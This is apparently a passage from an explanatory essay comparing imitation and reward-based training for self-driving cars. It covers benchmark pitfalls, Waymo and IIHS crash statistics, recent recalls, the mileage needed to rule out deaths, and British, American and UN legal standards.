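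Even perfect realism would not guarantee predictability. If 60% of drivers wait at a gap and 40% go, a policy that chooses randomly in those proportions is realistic, but someone who knows only the percentages will guess wrong at least 40% of the time. A car that always waits is less realistic but easier to predict. Human drivers reduce the uncertainty by slowing early or making eye contact, so a realistic car would also have to slow early when it was going to wait.

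### What engineers can foresee

Engineers have to predict how the car will behave before it reaches the road. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser compare the two training methods to ways of managing an employee in *When Engineering Meets Economics*. An employer can prescribe behaviour or pay for results. Prescribed behaviour is predictable but works poorly in new situations, while paying for results allows flexibility but makes decisions harder to interpret. They class behaviour cloning as prescribing behaviour, and reinforcement learning from a sparse reward (one given only when a task ends) as paying for results.

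However, prescribed behaviour is predictable because it follows explicit rules, which a cloned network does not have. Di and colleagues themselves note that such a network may brake where people normally would not, if the demonstrations lacked a similar scene. Training with rewards also produces unexpected behaviour, and they cite a car that was meant to regulate the speed of traffic but learned to zigzag across the lanes.

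Engineers can predict different things from a stated reward and a set of recordings. At the narrow gap, the payoffs give them good reason to expect that a well-trained car will avoid crashing into its copies, but not to expect a particular car to go first. They can estimate that from recordings. If drivers with the parked vehicles on their side waited in 450 of 500 recordings, a good clone should wait about 90% of the time. When a fallen tree blocks half the road and no recording exists, the reward is more useful. A penalty for collisions suggests that the car will try to avoid the tree, but not whether it will stop or drive round.

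Even with a fixed reward, a policy's behavior can change without a noticeable change in its score. In both the 2024 and 2026 studies, the plain self-play policy kept moving away from human driving throughout training, though its results were much like those of the anchored policy. Two versions of the same software could therefore score equally well but behave differently at a junction. The anchor kept this divergence small, which should make a retrained policy more human-like and easier to predict.

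Near-identical scenes are difficult for either method. Suppose a car waiting to turn left has a 27% chance of going when the oncoming car is 4.8 seconds away, 50% at 5 seconds and 73% at 5.2. If it chooses at random with these probabilities, it may go one time and wait the next in the same situation. If it always takes the more probable action, it acts the same way each time, but its decision flips at 5 seconds, so a tiny error in measuring the gap can reverse it. Chang and colleagues found that drawing from the five most probable actions generally gives higher realism scores than always taking the top one, so the setting that makes a car most repeatable can also make it look less human.

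Engineers can find the point where the car's decision switches by changing the oncoming car's arrival time in a simulator, a tenth of a second at a time. A handwritten rule has a switching point too, but engineers can read it in the code. A network's switching point may also depend on the oncoming car's size, the curve of the road or a nearby cyclist, and engineers cannot test every combination.

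A policy's performance on familiar scenes may not predict its performance on new ones well. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested policies on their 200 training scenes and on 10,000 new ones, with every car running the same policy. The clone's collision rate barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.1%, but plain self-play's rose from 4.0% to 8.9% and HR-PPO's from 3.0% to 6.4%. The reward-trained policies were still safer than the clone, but their results on the training scenes overstated how safe they would be. Training on thousands of different scenes should narrow this gap in performance, as the later study's results with more scenes suggest.

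Engineers can make the car easier to predict by adding rules that override the network, such as a speed cap. Di and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Each rule requires a specific response to a condition that the car can check instantly, such as braking when the distance to the car ahead falls below a threshold. Engineers can then state what the car will do whenever the condition holds, provided the sensors measure the distance correctly. At the narrow gap, a rule that makes the car brake can prevent the crash, but if the other driver also stops, both cars wait.

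## What crash records and simulator scores can show

To show that imitation or reward makes driving safer, a test must measure safety well and keep everything except the training method the same. A rule that overrides the network, for example, changes how a car drives but not how it learned. Simulator benchmarks come closer to isolating the training method, since many policies can drive the same scenes, but their scores can be misleading measures of safety. Crash records measure real harm, but no two fleets differ only in how their cars learned to drive.

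### Distance from the human path

Open-loop benchmarks often score a policy by its average displacement error, the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example where this score is misleading. A human drives at 100 km/h. One policy plans to stay in the lane at 70 km/h, so it falls another 8.3 metres behind the human every second, and its average error is 18.75 metres. Another policy keeps up with the human but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, and its average error is only 0.90 metres. A simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car zero.

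Displacement error also favours imitation, because it penalises even safe departures from the recorded path. NAVSIM removes this bias, but it can favour reward-trained policies if their training reward uses much the same formula as the NAVSIM score, as PaIR-Drive's did.

NAVSIM's first competition, in 2024, drew 463 submissions from 143 teams. The score doesn't account for planning time or memory use, so a policy can do well even if no car could run it. KE:SAI adds that teams now often accept a lot of extra complexity for small gains.

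The AlpaSim closed-loop challenge, which KE:SAI runs with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, is meant to fix these problems. Policies must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second. The organisers run the official tests on thousands of hidden scenes from ten countries, and each team gets the same fixed number of attempts, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test. Teams can still use different networks and data, so a win would not show that the training method was the reason.

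Benchmarks also have to combine easy and hard scenes into one score, and the mix can decide the winner. In BehaviorBench, for instance, plain self-play beat the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in busy scenes and lost to it in ordinary ones. KE:SAI is exploring item response theory, a method from educational testing, as an alternative to averaging. In its simplest form, the chance that a policy with ability θ passes a scene of difficulty *b* is

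$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A policy with an ability of 1 passes a scene of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a scene of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. Researchers estimate both ability and difficulty from the results, so adding a thousand easy scenes does not by itself change which policy ranks higher. But this version gives each policy a single ability, which doesn't fit a planner that negotiates well but cannot get past roadworks.

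### Beating the human in simulated traffic

Several policies now score higher than human drivers on val14. With reactive traffic, TerraZero scores 94.19, while Wu and colleagues list the recorded human drivers at 82.05. The humans' score for avoiding at-fault collisions is 85.69, which would mean that they caused a crash in about one scene in seven, but they caused no such crashes on the real road.

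The low score comes from replaying the human's path among cars that no longer behave as they did in the recording. Suppose the human followed another car at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind. In the simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model controls the car in front, which travels at 13 m/s. A person would slow down, but the replayed car continues at 15 m/s and hits the car in front ten seconds later. The benchmark counts this as an at-fault collision by the human.

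Replaying the other cars as well would remove this problem, but the comparison would then favour the human, whose path fits the recorded traffic exactly. A fair comparison needs a person who can react, such as a volunteer in a driving simulator, or a good enough model of a human driver.

The val14 scores also show how much a planner can improve without a change in training method. FlowDrive, the imitation planner, scores 85.37 by itself. When its developers add guidance and use PDM-Closed's scoring rules to choose among its paths, it scores 92.96, closing most of its gap with TerraZero. On InterPlan, the same scoring rules raise FlowDrive's score by only about 7 points, to 44.05, which is still far below TerraZero's, so they do not make up for everything the policy failed to learn.

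Wu and colleagues also adjust TerraZero's inputs, including its reward weights, for each benchmark, though the policy and the scoring rules stay the same. A car on the road would need one setting for both ordinary streets and accident sites, or a reliable way to choose between settings.

### Waymo's crash record

Real roads avoid the problem of artificial traffic, and Waymo has by far the best-documented record on them. In September 2026, Waymo reported on more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures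 count every crash, regardless of who caused it.

Waymo calculates the human injury crash rate from police records in the areas where its cars drive, excluding freeways. It raises that rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an adjusted rate of 3.91 for human drivers.

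Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the crash reports that operators of driverless cars had to file between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of the car on a driveway, so the researchers read 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

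Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time, and their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. Because there were only 64 crashes, random variation alone gives that reduction a range of roughly 59% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities agree less well.

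| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | −82% | −68% |
| Phoenix | −72% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −62% | −71% |
| Austin | −79% | +4% |

The two columns cover different periods and kinds of crash, and IIHS had little data from Austin. But the choice of human benchmark probably explains part of the gap in San Francisco. After adjusting for where its cars drive, Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.03 in Phoenix. IIHS instead compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's advantage is large by either method, but its size depends on which human drivers are used for comparison.

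Empty trips may make robotaxis' driving look safer than it is. A crash can injure fewer people when the robotaxi has no passenger, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes in its account of the IIHS study. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. However, Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. That measure depends much less on how many people are in the car, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

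Crash records also hint at whether other drivers can anticipate the car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it and make up nearly half of the total.

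One explanation is that Waymo's cars sometimes brake when the driver behind does not expect it. Another is that even a predictable car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. The records do not distinguish between these explanations, but they count against the idea that Waymo's cars surprise following drivers more often than human drivers do.

### Failures without crashes

Waymo's recalls concern situations that its crash figures hardly reflect. In December 2025 it recalled its software because robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo had finished installing the correction on 17 November. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that most of the reported incidents happened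 after that date, and in November 2026 it began investigating whether the correction had worked.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies opened investigations. A recall that year concerned flooded roads.

Freeway roadworks caused Waymo's most serious setback. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs.

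California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a lasting fix.

A second recall on the same day concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already installed a fix for this problem.

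These failures can occur alongside a very low crash rate, because the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The incidents also involve the kind of rare situation that supporters of imitation and supporters of reward disagree about. But Waymo has not published what went wrong inside the system. A car may enter a closed lane because it failed to detect the cones, relied on an outdated map, or detected everything correctly and chose badly. Only the last would be a failure of the driving policy, which could have learned the mistake through either imitation or reward.

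### What the companies have disclosed

No company has published the exact mix of imitation and reward used to train the cars it operates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras, radar, laser scanners, detailed maps and a few large models. Waymo uses larger models to train smaller ones that the car's computer can run. It also says its simulator, in which other traffic reacts to the car, makes reinforcement learning possible.

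Waymo uses an AI critic to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation. The critic checks for danger, traffic violations, rough braking and awkward turns. Waymo keeps it separate from the driving software so that the software does not evaluate itself. In June 2026 the company introduced ReD, a virtual human driver meant to help its robotaxis avoid accidents. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that Waymo compared ReD to a crash-test dummy for behaviour.

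A separate onboard safety system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that would violate them or risk a collision. Waymo says this system, too, uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The company's published research covers both large-scale imitation and the combined method BC-SAC, but does not show how much its current cars rely on imitation or reward.

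Tesla says its driving network imitates good human drivers, and Xiaomi has chosen self-play without human demonstrations for its road tests. The British company Wayve started with reward learning in 2018, when it taught a car to follow a lane on a real road by rewarding it for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over. Wayve's later models need local recordings in some new cities, which suggests that they rely heavily on human driving.

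The crash data needed to compare the three companies does not exist. American operators have to report crashes but not the number of miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for the former robotaxi company Cruise and 10 for the robotaxi company Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates. Tesla's published safety figures are for cars with a supervising driver, so they are not comparable with Waymo's.

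### Why fleets cannot separate the two methods

Even complete crash data would not show which training method is safer, because the fleets differ in other ways too. Waymo's cars have laser scanners, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo's cars work in mapped areas of cities with little snow, while Tesla's customers drive almost anywhere. Some fleets also get help from remote staff, and the federal crash reports don't distinguish between remote driving and remote advice.

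An onboard safety check can completely hide the difference between two driving policies. Suppose one fleet's policy proposes a dangerous path every 10,000 miles and its safety check catches 99% of them. Another fleet's policy proposes one every 1,000 miles, but its check catches 99.9%. In both fleets, one dangerous path gets through every million miles, so their crash rates would be the same even though the second policy proposes dangerous paths ten times as often.

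A company could run a much better experiment within its own fleet. It would train two policies on the same network, one by imitation and one with reward, then assign them at random to cars with the same sensors, maps and safety checks. If their injury crash rates per mile are λ₁ and λ₂, the distance each group has to drive is about

$$N\approx\frac{7.84\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

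Suppose one policy has Waymo's rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and another has half that rate. The cars running each policy would need to drive about 66 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If the second policy's rate were only 10% lower, each group would need to drive about 2.1 billion miles.

The company could get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events. If the onboard check blocked a path once every 1,000 miles, 1.5 million miles per group would be enough to detect a 10% difference in the rate of blocked paths. The company would still have to show that fewer blocked paths mean fewer injuries. A policy could learn to stay just inside the check's limits, which would reduce the count without making the car safer.

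### How many miles it takes to rule out deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and the hardest to measure because they are so rare. If a fleet has a true death rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. A fleet that has driven *N* miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below

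$$r<\frac{3}{N}$$

Under the rule of three in statistics, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than 3/n per mile. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than that, and 500 million to show that it is twice as safe.

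Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving driverless cars up to the end of 2024. With Waymo's 50 million miles, the rule of three only shows that the rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the national average. The absence of deaths alone therefore doesn't rule out that the cars were much more dangerous than human drivers.

Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but its record now includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the death counts in this comparison because the national rate includes every death, regardless of fault. With one death on record, a fleet needs about 395 million miles to support the same claim. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for robotaxis because it includes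 freeways and country roads.

The evidence is clearer for outcomes less severe than death. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or worse in 220.6 million miles, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 50. Even allowing for luck, the true rate is very probably at least 80% below the human rate. This makes a higher death rate unlikely, but it doesn't prove a lower one, because a system could prevent most ordinary crashes and still fail in a rare situation that kills several people at once.

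These calculations all assume that the car stays the same while it drives the miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 250 million miles would take about 15 months. Few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long, and a newly trained policy has no crash record of its own.

### What the law asks for

Legal standards apply to how a car drives, regardless of how it learned. Some assess its conduct at each moment, while others assess outcomes such as crashes. Di and colleagues point out that the two can conflict. A car might break a traffic law to avoid a crash, and its maker would then have to explain and justify the decision.

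Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both safety and legal driving. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. A car must also be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A driving policy that rolled through stop signs could therefore fail the legal requirement even if it never hit anyone.

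American regulators can also act on how a vehicle drives, even if nobody has been hurt. NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and California banned Waymo from freeways after incidents that injured no one.

United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, which many countries apply, prohibit the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The test for what is preventable uses a simple model of a competent driver who starts to brake after a fixed delay. If that driver would have avoided hitting a car that cut in, the automated system must avoid it too.

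The British standard of a careful and competent driver is also hard to test with crash records, because Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these impaired and distracted drivers account for half of all injury crashes but only a tenth of the miles. The rate for everyone else would then be about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.91, and Waymo's rate of 0.71 would be 67% lower instead of 82%.

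No public database records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so Waymo has also compared its cars in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard. This comparison needs no mileage data and can test a new driving policy before it reaches the road, but its result depends on how well the model represents a good driver and how realistically the simulated traffic responds.
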